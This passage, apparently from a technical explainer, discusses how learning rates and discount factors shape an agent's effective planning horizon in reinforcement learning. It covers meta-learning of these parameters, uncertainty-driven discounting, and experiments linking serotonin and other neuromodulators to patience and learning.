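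One common compromise is to start with a large α and reduce it. The coin argument still applies if the chance of heads changes from toss to toss, so the learned horizon is roughly the sum of all the learning rates used so far. A rate of 1/t on the t-th visit gives every past target equal weight, which OIST recommends when the environment does not change. However, the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows only logarithmically, so on the chain, the state 20 steps back would need roughly 530 million episodes to reach half its final value. Its early targets came from a neighbour whose estimate was still near zero, and they count as much as later ones. With a rate of 1/t^0.6, which falls more slowly, about 250 episodes are enough.

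*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves a general version of this for Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each state. With a rate of 1/t, the paper's bound on learning time grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), and it gives an example where this growth is unavoidable. With a rate of 1/t^ω, for ω between ½ and 1, the bound grows only polynomially. A third schedule reduces α linearly to zero by the end of training. On the chain, this schedule still reaches half the horizon that a constant rate would, and the noise fades as training ends. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* notes that this schedule has performed well in practice, while constant rates leave a lasting error and polynomial ones can be too slow.

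### The capture-the-flag experiment

*Dynamic Discounting in Decision-Making* (Martin and Jhala, 2022) varies learning rates and discounting in a game that offers both quick and delayed rewards. Two teams of up to five workers compete on a 9×9 map to bring a flag from the centre back to their base within 2,000 time steps. The agent gets 0.1 for holding the flag and 1 for attacking an opponent who holds it. It gets 100 for returning the flag, another 100 for winning, and −100 for a draw or loss. An impulsive agent might therefore collect small rewards and never take the flag home.

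They trained neural networks for 10 million time steps each, comparing two starting learning rates (0.00025 and 0.005), three schedules for changing the rate during training, and three discount functions. The "linear" schedule lowers the rate steadily, the "decreasing" schedule multiplies it by 0.98 at every update, and the "confidence" schedule multiplies the starting rate by the probability that the agent gives to its preferred action.

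Agents on the decreasing schedule did best, returning the flag about twice as many times as agents on either of the others. They held the flag for 225 time steps on average, compared with 324 for the confidence schedule and 457 for the linear one. Martin and Jhala suggest that agents on the decreasing schedule that learned early to return the flag then had a learning rate too low for small rewards to change that behavior, while agents on the linear schedule overreacted to games in which they had failed.

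On the chain, this schedule would be a poor choice. The rates add up to at most 50 times the starting rate, so an agent that starts at α = 0.1 never learns a horizon much beyond five steps. The game agents, however, were neural networks trained by another method, and preserving a good strategy may have mattered more for them than carrying rewards back. The evidence is thin, because Martin and Jhala don't report the number of training runs or any significance tests, and the spreads are as large as the averages (225 ± 269 against 457 ± 463). They compare the schedules but not the two starting rates, and they average over one setting at a time, so the results do not show how the learning rate and the discounting interact.

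The discounting results are even harder to interpret. Agents with what the paper calls geometric discounting, γⁱ, returned far fewer flags than those with "exponential" discounting, e^(−γi), or hyperbolic discounting. The geometric agents often grabbed the flag and formed a blockade around the worker who held it, and Martin and Jhala conclude that they were more impulsive. Yet the geometric and "exponential" formulas give the same kind of curve and differ only in steepness. At γ = 0.99, the geometric formula multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99 per step, and the exponential one multiplies it by about 0.37. If the code follows the printed formulas, the exponential agents returned more flags despite having a much shorter horizon in their training objective. Perhaps the steep discount made learning easier, but the experiment doesn't test that.

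### Algorithms that set α and γ themselves

Good meta-parameter values depend on the task and on how far learning has progressed, so several groups have had the algorithm adjust them. Schweighofer and Doya's method adds small random changes to the meta-parameters and moves each one in whichever direction raised the reward. They tested it on a control problem and on a decision task in which a person presses one of two buttons. It found near-optimal settings and readjusted them when the environment changed. It also needed five extra parameters, so they asked whether "meta-meta-learning" would be necessary.

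Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition*, instead used selection among twelve copies of a learner with slightly different settings. After every 100 episodes, copies with higher game scores were more likely to continue, and they added a little random noise to some settings. Because selection used the undiscounted score, it could favour long-term effects that the inner learning rule discounted.

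In all five games α fell by about a factor of ten or more from its starting value of 0.001. The discount factor, which started at 0.99, stayed within a narrow band:

| Game | Final γ | Effective horizon (steps) | λ, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ-Tetris | 0.9908 | 109 | 0.55 → 0.19 |
| 10×10 Tetris | 0.9886 | 88 | 0.55 → 0.13 |
| Alien | 0.9953 | 213 | 0.8 → about 0.75 |
| Amidar | 0.9880 | 83 | 0.8 → about 0.9 |
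| Assault | 0.9973 | 370 | 0.8 → about 0.9 |

In 10×10 Tetris and Alien, γ fell and then rose, which resembles Agent57's move from low to higher discount factors in some games. The method could also recover from a bad start. In SZ-Tetris, one set of agents with γ fixed at 0.8 averaged 3 points, while agents that started with the same settings but could change them reached about 270. Some of this gain may have come from the competition itself, since a selected copy passes on what it has learned as well as its settings.

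Meta-gradient methods adjust γ using derivatives instead of competition. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) update the agent with the current γ, then evaluate the updated agent on fresh experience using a fixed reference value γ′. The algorithm takes the derivative of that result with respect to γ and moves γ slightly in the direction that would have produced a better update. They set the schedule for α by hand.

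To choose γ′, they trained ordinary agents on 57 Atari games with several fixed discount factors. The median score, as a percentage of human performance, was 144% at γ = 0.99, 212% at 0.995, 209% at 0.998 and 115% at 0.999. All the agents trained for 200 million frames with the same learning-rate schedule, yet those with a nominal horizon of 1,000 steps (γ = 0.999) did worse than those with a horizon of 100 (γ = 0.99). This could be because agents learn slowly about distant rewards, or because the returns are noisier. When the algorithm adjusted γ during training, with γ′ = 0.995, the median rose to 268%, and when it also adjusted λ, the median reached 293%.

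The reference value strongly influences the result. In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) extended the method to more settings, including the weights on different parts of the training objective, which act somewhat like separate learning rates. The γ that governed the agent's behaviour converged to 0.995, the reference value they had chosen by hand. Auxiliary parts of the network, which only helped it to learn useful features, often ended up with lower discount factors.

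In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) tested self-tuning agents on a simple task that required a long horizon, starting from γ = 0.95. Standard versions failed to raise γ and settled on the short-sighted policy. The evaluation was supposed to use γ′, but it relied on state values calculated with the agent's own lower γ. Those values gave distant rewards too little weight, so the evaluation favoured short-sighted behaviour and pushed γ down further. When the values were calculated with γ′ instead, the agents raised γ and solved the task. The values were exact, so slow learning of them cannot explain the failure. In the video game Snake, the agents had to learn their value estimates, and the corrected version learned a second set with γ′. Starting from γ = 0.8, both versions eventually reached the maximum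 score, but the corrected one learned faster.

More recent work has returned to α. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, borrow an idea from theories of the brain and set

α = E / (E + A)

where E is uncertainty from lack of knowledge and A is uncertainty from randomness in the outcomes themselves. The agent learns quickly when it has much to find out and slowly when the outcomes are merely noisy. They tested it on a task of choosing between slot machines whose payouts change from time to time. A choice there has no later consequences to learn about, so the test measures adaptation and not horizon.

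### What changes in a large neural network

None of these experiments varies only the learning rate of a large network and measures how far-sighted the resulting policy is. The αk rule is also unlikely to apply directly to such a network. In the chain, each state has its own estimate, but a network uses the same weights for all states, so one update can change the estimates for thousands of them. That could spread information about a distant reward much faster than one state per episode, but it could also spread mistakes. Common optimisers, including the one Xu and colleagues used, also rescale each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so the learning rate is no longer the fraction of the error that the agent corrects.

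For language models the effect may be weaker still. When trainers give one undiscounted score to a whole response, the first and last tokens receive credit in the same update, as in the one-link version of the chain. A low learning rate would then slow all learning, but it wouldn't delay credit for early choices much more than for late ones. This is less true if the training method also calculates value estimates from other value estimates.

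Researchers could directly test whether the learning rate limits an agent's horizon by training copies of the same network at different learning rates until they earn equal reward. They could then change only a later consequence of some action and see which copies change their choice.

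## How uncertainty about the future shortens the useful horizon

An agent that has finished learning and has no preference for early reward may still benefit from favouring it, because later rewards are usually less certain. A later reward may never arrive, the agent may misjudge its size, or the agent's model of the world may be wrong about how to reach it. In each case, the agent's best choice can look like that of an agent with a lower γ. However, better information can remove the effect of uncertainty but not a preference for early reward.

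### A chance that the future never arrives

Suppose an agent does not discount at all, but at every step there is a chance h that the run ends and it gets nothing more. It survives k steps with probability (1−h)ᵏ, so a reward r that lies k steps away is worth (1−h)ᵏr on average. This is the same as discounting with

γ = 1 − h

A corridor robot that doesn't discount future rewards should take the near charger if its chance of breaking down at each step, h, is more than about 20.5%. Its effective horizon is 1/h, the average number of steps before the run ends.

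In continuous time, the hazard rate λ replaces h. The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which gives γ = e^(−λ). Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that an agent with a single γ behaves as if it knew this rate exactly. They build on Peter Sozou's 1998 analysis of discounting when the rate is unknown.

Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, so that low rates are the most likely but high ones are possible. To find its chance of surviving to time t, the agent averages e^(−λt) over all the rates:

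s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) · e^(−λt) dλ
= (1/κ) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(t + 1/κ)) dλ
= (1/κ) · 1/(t + 1/κ)
= 1/(1 + κt)

This hyperbolic curve flattens out at long delays because an agent that is still running after a long time is probably in one of the safer environments. With κ = 0.2, the chance of surviving 20 steps is 20%. If the agent knew that the rate was exactly 0.2, the chance would be 1.8%.

Replacing an unknown rate with its mean therefore makes an agent look less patient than it is. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, use this error on purpose. They model an app that nudges simulated people, who discount hyperbolically, towards a distant goal. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an app using γ = e^(−κ) sends every nudge a person needs, though it may also send unnecessary ones.

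The agent also lowers its estimate of the hazard rate the longer it survives. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) give the formula for this update in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. For an exponential prior with mean κ, the expected rate after surviving to time t is κ/(1+κt), so with κ = 0.2 it falls from 0.2 to 0.04 after 20 steps.

This changes the earlier example, in which the hyperbolic agent planned to wait for 2 units at step 30 but then took 1 unit at step 20. If the agent updates its estimate of the hazard, its discount curve flattens to 1/(1+0.04t) by step 20. Two units ten steps later are then worth 1.43, more than the 1 unit available immediately, so the agent keeps to its plan. An unknown hazard causes reversals only if the agent keeps returning to its original estimate, as it might if every new offer carried a new unknown risk.

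A constant hazard is equivalent to discounting only if the agent's actions don't affect the hazard. Suppose the corridor robot has a 25% chance of breaking down at each step. The fast charger is then worth 10 × 0.75⁴ = 3.16, less than the 4 units on its left. If the robot can spend its first step on a repair that cuts the risk to 5% for each later step, the fast charger becomes worth 0.75 × 10 × 0.95⁴ = 6.11, so the robot should make the repair and then walk right. For a robot that never breaks down but discounts with γ = 0.75, the repair only delays the charger by a step, which lowers its value from 3.16 to 2.37.

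Fedus and colleagues also found a way to train agents with hyperbolic weights, even though the temporal-difference update needs a single γ. Since the hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential ones, as derived above, their agent learns a separate set of values for each of many discount factors and averages them. On Atari games, agents that learned the extra values often did better than a strong existing agent, whether or not they used those values to discount hyperbolically.

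### Noisy forecasts

Even a reward that is certain to arrive can have too little influence on a choice if the agent can't tell in advance how good it will be. Gabaix and Laibson (2017) analyse this case in *Myopia and Discounting*. Their agent is perfectly patient, but when it imagines a future event with true value u, it gets a noisy signal s = u + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero. The signal is noisier for more distant events, and in their main case the variance of the noise is σ_ε²t, where t is the time until the event.

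The agent also knows what events of this type are usually like. Their values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_u². Bayes' rule combines the two sources, and the weight on the signal is σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²t). Dividing top and bottom by σ_u² gives

best estimate of u = μ + D(t)(s − μ)

D(t) = 1/(1 + at), with a = σ_ε²/σ_u²

The less noisy the signal, the further the estimate moves from μ toward s. Signals are right on average, so if μ = 0 the average estimate is D(t)u. With a = 0.1, a reward ten periods away has half the influence of an immediate one. An observer who knew the true values would conclude that the agent discounts hyperbolically, which Gabaix and Laibson call "as-if discounting". An exponential curve would require the noise variance to grow roughly exponentially with delay, an assumption they consider "heroic".

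This process pulls estimates towards μ, whereas ordinary discounting pulls them towards zero. Delay can therefore make a good outcome look more attractive, which can't happen under ordinary discounting. If μ = 1 and a = 0.1, a reward worth ½ appears to be worth 0.75 from ten periods away, and more from further away.

These agents can also reverse their choices as a reward comes closer, because they can then predict it more accurately. They have no reason to commit to a choice in advance, since that would only stop them from using the better information.

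Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys chose between rewards on a computer screen. The monkeys acted as if they discounted by 10% per second in an abstract task, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with similar timing. A general preference for early reward should have appeared in both tasks, so the result fits the idea that the monkeys did not understand the abstract one. People who score higher on intelligence tests also tend to choose more patiently. Better forecasting would explain this, as would many other differences between people.

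### Planning with a model learned from little data

An agent may also be wrong about where its actions lead. Suppose it has tried every action n times in each state, estimated the transition probabilities, and computed the best policy for this estimated model. Its final score uses a discount factor γₑ, but it can plan with a lower γ.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a limit on how much value the agent can lose compared with the truly optimal policy. With probability at least 1−p,

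loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/[(1−γₑ)(1−γ)] + [2R/(1−γ)²] × √[log(2SAN/p)/(2n)]

Here R is the largest possible reward, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. N is the number of policies that are optimal at the chosen γ for at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from neglecting late rewards, and it is zero when γ = γₑ. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with γ, partly because errors add up over a longer plan and partly because N grows. At γ = 0, transitions don't matter, so the only policy that can be optimal (if there are no ties) is to take the highest immediate reward. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. The more policies the agent has to choose from, the more likely a poor one is to look best by chance, a problem called overfitting. More data shrink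 the second term, so the γ that minimises the limit rises.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and γₑ = 0.99. The agents learned their models from 5 to 50 runs of ten random steps each. The best planning γ averaged about 0.4 to 0.65 and rose with the amount of data.

The same pattern appeared in a program that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. An intermediate search depth scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

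The random problems probably favour low discount factors. Each action can lead to any of five of the ten states, so its effects soon fade and the agent loses little by ignoring the later ones. At γ = 0.65, the corridor robot would always take the near charger, no matter how accurate its map was.

The formula is also a poor guide to which discount factor works best. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated it for problems of this type. The formula gives its lowest limit at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples, and at γₑ only with more than 900,000. When they repeated the experiment, however, intermediate values already worked best with a few dozen runs. They also got nearly the same benefit by having the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random, so an agent can guard against overfitting without shortening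 its horizon.

### Why a low discount factor acts like a penalty

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly what a lower γ does in temporal-difference learning. A regulariser is an addition to the training objective that discourages extreme estimates. Multiply the prediction error for the lower γ by γₑ/γ and rearrange:

(γₑ/γ)[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] = [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s)] − [(γₑ−γ)/γ]V(s)

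The first bracket on the right is the prediction error for the full γₑ, with rewards scaled up slightly. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero. Adding a penalty of cV(s)² to the objective, with c = (γₑ−γ)/(2γ), has the same effect. Once the learning rate is rescaled to match, learning with γₑ and this penalty makes the same updates as learning with γ. For γₑ = 0.99, c is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5.

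In statistics, a squared penalty has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. A low γ therefore works much like the prior in Gabaix and Laibson's model with μ = 0, since both keep an agent from relying on large values estimated from poor evidence.

Amit and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random versions of a 4×4 grid, where the agent had to estimate the values of a random walk at γₑ = 0.99. With little data, a lower γ made the estimates more accurate. Keeping γ at 0.99 and adding a standard penalty on the size of the learned weights worked about as well.

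The lower γ helped most when the data covered all states evenly and the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid. With uneven data, the agent rarely updates its estimates for the states it seldom visits, so the pull towards zero is weakest there, even though those estimates are likely to be the least reliable.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

An agent's useful horizon can shorten when its sensors leave out something important, and more data will not help much. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, generated 10,000 random problems with ten states, then merged states so that the agent could observe only eight, six, four, two or one. For each version they computed the Blackwell discount factor, the threshold above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy. The threshold tended to fall as states merged. When all the states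 looked the same, an agent with γ = 0 did as well as any other.

Part of this fall comes from how the states were merged. The calculation assumes that an agent in a merged state is equally likely to be in any of the original ones, whatever it did beforehand. This removes any lasting effect an action has within the merged group, which takes away one reason to look ahead.

Their second experiment doesn't depend on that assumption. They trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 1 for each step up to 500, and added random noise to the sensor readings. They trained ten agents for each combination of five discount factors and three noise levels. With exact readings, the highest γ, 0.98, scored best. With moderate noise, a lower γ could score better, and with heavy noise no γ worked. Better sensors should restore the advantage of a long horizon here, and a memory that lets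 the agent average several readings might too.

The useful horizon can also differ between states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. The agent learned significantly more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

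### What happens when predictions improve

An agent that acts short-sightedly only because its forecasts are poor should become more far-sighted as they improve, while an agent that prefers early reward should stay short-sighted even with perfect forecasts. An example from Gabaix and Laibson can be extended to test this.

A driver sees a distant pothole. Swerving now has a reward of −2, and hitting the hole will have a reward of −4. Most potholes are small, so the driver's prior for the reward of hitting one has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. From this distance the noise variance is 9, so she puts a weight of only 1/10 on what she sees. Her average estimate is −1 + (1/10)(−4 + 1) = −1.3, which is better than −2, so she stays on course.

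An impatient driver has the same eyesight and prior as she does but gives the impact only 0.3 of its full weight because it lies in the future. The table shows how each driver values the impact, on average, as the view improves.

| Noise variance | Patient driver | Impatient driver |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1.3, stays on course | −0.39, stays on course |
| 1 | −2.5, swerves | −0.75, stays on course |
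| 0 | −4, swerves | −1.2, stays on course |

Both drivers hit the hole when the view is poor, so an observer could not tell which one was patient. The patient driver starts to swerve once the noise variance drops below 2, but the impatient one never swerves for this hole. Better forecasts still affect the impatient driver, who would swerve for a hole that she knew carried a penalty of 7. To find out whether an agent is patient, an observer therefore has to check whether it still undervalues later outcomes once it can predict them accurately.

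Learning agents show a similar effect. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) study an agent that faces a series of related tasks and uses what it learned in earlier ones to model the next. In one test on a random ten-state problem, they mixed accurate prior knowledge into the agent's estimated model. The more weight they gave that knowledge, the longer the best planning horizon became and the less value the agent lost.

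A real hazard is different. If the robot breaks down at random 25% of the time, learning that rate precisely does not make the fast charger easier to reach. Only forecasting individual breakdowns would help. The robot survives long enough to reach the fast charger in 32% of runs. If it could recognise those runs in advance, it should walk right in those runs and left in the rest.

A fixed γ does not adjust to new data either. Suppose engineers train an agent with γ = 0.9 because they have too little data to use 0.99. If they later collect more data without changing γ, the agent's estimates get closer to the correct values for γ = 0.9, and it stays short-sighted. The engineers chose 0.9 because of uncertainty, but in a test like the pothole example the agent would look as if it simply preferred early reward.

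### Pessimism and risk

Discounting reduces the weight of both good and bad outcomes according to their delay. A pessimistic agent gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify, whatever their delay. A risk-averse agent may accept a lower average reward in return for less variation. For example, it might choose a certain 4 units over an even chance of 10 or nothing, and the discount factor doesn't affect that choice if both options are available now.

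Pessimism and discounting can have the same effect when the future holds only possible gains. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for agents that learn only from a fixed dataset, the optimal values for a lower γ equal the pessimistic values taken over a set of possible models.

In a simple case, no reward is negative, and the agent plans as if each step carries a probability of 1 − γ/γₑ of entering a state that gives no reward from then on. For each step into the future, it multiplies a reward by γₑ for the delay and by γ/γₑ for the risk, which is the same as discounting with γ. This argument requires zero to be the lowest possible reward.

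Pessimism about a future danger can make an agent more far-sighted. Suppose changing course carries a penalty of 2 now, and the patient driver thinks there is a 90% chance that the hole ahead is small, with a penalty of 1, and a 10% chance that it is large, with a penalty of 4. She expects to lose 1.3 by hitting it, so she stays on course. A pessimist who gives the large hole a 40% chance expects to lose 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, so he accepts the penalty of 2 now to avoid the later harm. A lower discount factor would have the opposite effect. Multiplying the later penalty by 0.9 would reduce his expected loss from 2.2 to 1.98, which is enough to keep him on course.

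In nine cases out of ten, the pessimist accepts a harm of 2 to avoid a hole that would have done him a harm of only 1. His behaviour could also mislead an observer who knew the true odds and tried to infer his discount factor. To explain why he swerves, the observer would have to conclude that the pessimist weights later harm more than one and a half times as heavily as immediate harm.

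## Serotonin, dopamine and the brain's settings for patience and learning

Animals face similar choices about timing and learning to those of artificial agents. A mouse can wait at a feeder or look for food elsewhere, and after an empty visit it can give up on the feeder or treat the visit as bad luck. In *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* (2002), the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four brain chemicals carry or regulate the quantities that govern such choices in reinforcement learning.

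These chemicals are neuromodulators. Small groups of cells, mostly in the brain stem, make and release them across much of the brain, where they change how circuits respond and learn. OIST notes that this wide reach would suit them to broadcasting a signal or regulating a setting that many circuits share.

| Neuromodulator | Proposed role | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | Estimates rise, because the outcome beat expectations |
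| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Later rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Choices become less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | New experience changes estimates faster |

An agent with inverse temperature β picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value. For the corridor robot with γ = 0.9, going right is worth 6.56 and going left is worth 4. The robot goes right 93% of the time with β = 1, but only 56% of the time with β = 0.1. An observer who counted the robot's choices at β = 0.1 could easily mistake its randomness for impatience.

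Dopamine has the strongest evidence of the four. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) lists three classic patterns that all follow from δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). When a reward is unexpected, r is large while V(s) is near zero, and dopamine neurons fire strongly. Once a sound reliably precedes the reward, the value jumps at the sound, so the neurons fire then and respond much less to the reward. If the reward does not arrive, r is zero while V(s) is still high, and their firing drops.

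Changing dopamine levels also changes learning. Lan and Browning (2022), in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, describe an experiment in which one group took a drug that the body turns into dopamine and another took a drug that blocks a dopamine receptor. The first group had larger prediction-error signals in the striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and chose the most rewarding option more often than the second.

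### Serotonin and patience in people

The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food, so researchers can change serotonin levels through diet. In *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*, Tanaka, Schweighofer and colleagues (2007) gave 12 young men a different drink on each of three days. One contained no tryptophan, one a standard amount and one more than four times the standard amount. Six hours after each drink, the men lay in a brain scanner and chose between a small squirt of a soft drink that usually came soon and a squirt four times as large that usually took longer. They had to choose again every 2.5 seconds until a squirt arrived.

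Their choices did not differ significantly between the three days. If serotonin set one γ for the whole person, some choices should have changed. Suppose the small squirt is 5 seconds away and the large one 30 seconds away, a gap of ten steps. The large one is the better choice if 4γ¹⁰ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.87 per step.

Brain activity did change with tryptophan levels. Tanaka and colleagues calculated how the value of the coming reward would rise during each trial under six discount factors, from 0.6 to 0.99 per step, and looked for parts of the striatum whose activity followed each curve. After the standard drink, activity in the lower (ventral) striatum matched low discount factors and activity in the upper (dorsal) striatum matched high ones. Only the ventral match with low discount factors was still significant without tryptophan, and only the dorsal match with high discount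 factors was significant with extra tryptophan.

The statistical support for these shifts is modest. The trend across the three drinks had a p-value of 0.02 in the lower region and 0.01 in the upper one, in tests that looked for an effect in only one direction. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that a scanner can detect effects too small to alter choices, since the whole brain contributes to a choice. It's also possible that the activity they measured has little influence on this kind of choice.

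Schweighofer, Bertin and colleagues also changed tryptophan levels in *Low-serotonin levels increase delayed reward discounting in humans* (2008), but used a task in which people had to keep updating their estimates to earn as much as possible. This time, people with low serotonin chose the small, early reward more often, and a model fitted to their choices showed steeper discounting. Their learning speed and the randomness of their choices did not change significantly, as Doya's division of labour predicts.

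This is the best human evidence for the proposal, although it depends on a fitted model. Lan and Browning warn that fitted parameters often fail to carry over from one task or model to another. They also note that a change in learning rate can be hard to distinguish from a change in reward sensitivity when data are limited.

### Experiments that switch serotonin neurons on and off

Many of the brain's serotonin neurons lie in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster in the midbrain. Miyazaki and colleagues recorded from this cluster in rats in 2011. OIST reports that its serotonin neurons fired more while the rats waited for food or water.

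Researchers use optogenetics to test whether this activity causes patience. They genetically alter neurons so that light from an implanted fibre can switch them on or off. In 2014, Miyazaki and colleagues found that switching on serotonin neurons made mice waiting for a pellet keep their noses in a food port for longer. The stimulation did not lengthen spontaneous pokes, which suggests that it was not simply rewarding in itself.

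In a later experiment by the same group, published in *Nature Communications* in 2018, stimulation lengthened waiting when 75% of trials brought a reward, but not when 50% or 25% did. The effect was also larger when the mice could not predict when the reward would come. These results are harder to explain with a higher γ, which should lengthen waits at least a little at every probability, though some of these increases might be too small to detect.

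Miyazaki and colleagues proposed that serotonin makes the animal more confident that a reward is coming. This can explain the effect of timing. If a mouse knows that food always comes at 6 seconds, an empty port at 7 seconds means there will be none, however confident the mouse was at the start. If the delay can vary, an empty port is less informative. Suppose half the possible delays have passed. A mouse that began with 75% confidence should now be 60% confident, and one that began with 90% should be 82% confident, so the initial difference still matters.

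Serotonin might also make animals wait by suppressing movement, since a mouse that moves less will stay at the port. Testing this requires a task in which the animal has to work for the delayed reward. In *Activation of serotonin neurons promotes active persistence in a probabilistic foraging task*, Lottem, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) had mice poke repeatedly at a site that might or might not still provide rewards. Stimulating their serotonin neurons made the mice try for longer before giving up, the opposite of what a general suppression of movement would produce.

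In *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions*, Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) directly compared waiting and working. In the waiting task, a mouse had to hold its nose in the food port for 2, 6 or 10 seconds. In the working task, it had to press a lever 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. Some trials in each task never brought food, which let the researchers measure when the mice gave up.

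Stimulating serotonin neurons lengthened waiting in all eight mice, which waited an average of 15 seconds without it. It did not significantly change how long the same mice pressed the lever before giving up, which was about 49 seconds. After allowing for tiredness and other trends, Taira and colleagues found that stimulation slightly reduced the number of presses before a mouse first checked for food. Switching the neurons off shortened waiting in a separate group of five mice. In another six, it had no significant effect on how long or how often they pressed, though they left sooner after their last press.

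If serotonin set γ for every kind of behaviour, the effect should if anything have been larger for the lever, because small changes in γ compound over longer delays. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.96 per second increases the weight of a reward 15 seconds away by 17%, and of one 49 seconds away by 67%. However, Taira and colleagues suggest that the mice may have found pressing rewarding in itself, in which case their behaviour would have depended less on the food.

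Stimulation made Lottem's mice more persistent but slightly reduced lever pressing in Taira's, so the results on active behaviour still conflict. In Lottem's foraging task, a single poke could bring a reward immediately, while in Taira's task a single lever press usually only brought the mouse closer to one. A mouse that became more confident of a reward might therefore respond differently in the two tasks, but neither experiment measured confidence.

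An animal's patience can also depend on how much reward it would miss elsewhere while it waits. Lan and Browning describe models in which spending time τ on an action has an opportunity cost of τR̄, where R̄ is the average reward per unit of time. Suppose an animal that does not discount future rewards can get 3 units of reward by waiting 10 seconds. If its surroundings usually provide 0.1 units per second, it would miss 1 unit by waiting, so it should wait. If they usually provide 0.5 units per second, it would miss 5 units, so it should leave.

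Two studies connect the dorsal raphe with this kind of judgement. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (Priestley, Chiew and colleagues, 2025) reports distinctive activity there when monkeys moved from a highly motivated state, typical when rewards were plentiful, to a less motivated one. In *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy* (Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues, 2026), people accepted or rejected opportunities whose average value changed over time. Activity in the dorsal raphe, but not in the other neuromodulatory centres, accompanied their switches in policy. Stimulating serotonin neurons might therefore lengthen waiting by changing how good the alternatives seem.

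### Learning rates and two kinds of uncertainty

A mouse that finds a reward port empty has to decide how much to learn from the missing reward. In *Uncertainty, neuromodulation, and attention* (2005), Angela Yu and Peter Dayan distinguished two reasons a prediction can fail. Expected uncertainty is unreliability the animal already knows about, and unexpected uncertainty arises when the world seems to have changed. They proposed that acetylcholine signals the first and noradrenaline the second.

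Suppose a light predicts food correctly 70% of the time. The chance of two failures in a row is 9%, so they are weak evidence that anything has changed. If the light is normally right 95% of the time, the chance is only 0.25%, and a change becomes a much better explanation. A learner should adjust its estimates faster when the world has changed than when known noise explains the failures.

People use a higher learning rate when their environment is more changeable. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues asked volunteers to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green option. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase, the better colour was correct 80% of the time, but the better colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. The volunteers' choices fitted a higher learning rate in the volatile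 phase. This was sensible because an agent with a learning rate of α = 0.01 averages over roughly the last 100 trials, so it would have mixed together periods in which opposite answers were correct.

The experiment supports the idea that brains adjust α, but it doesn't show which chemical is responsible, because it measured learning rates and brain activity without changing acetylcholine or noradrenaline. OIST cites evidence that acetylcholine helps animals learn from new sensory inputs, which would fit either Doya's proposal or Yu and Dayan's. A single β oversimplifies noradrenaline's role. Researchers have proposed that short bursts of activity in noradrenaline neurons help an animal select the best response, while sustained activity encourages it to explore.

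Several experiments also connect serotonin with the learning rate. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* (Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed data from mice that chose between two water ports. On each trial, one port had a 40% chance of providing a new reward and the other had a 10% chance, and these odds swapped every 50 to 150 trials. On some choices, the researchers stimulated serotonin neurons for one second. In an earlier analysis, this stimulation showed no effect on which port the mice preferred overall.

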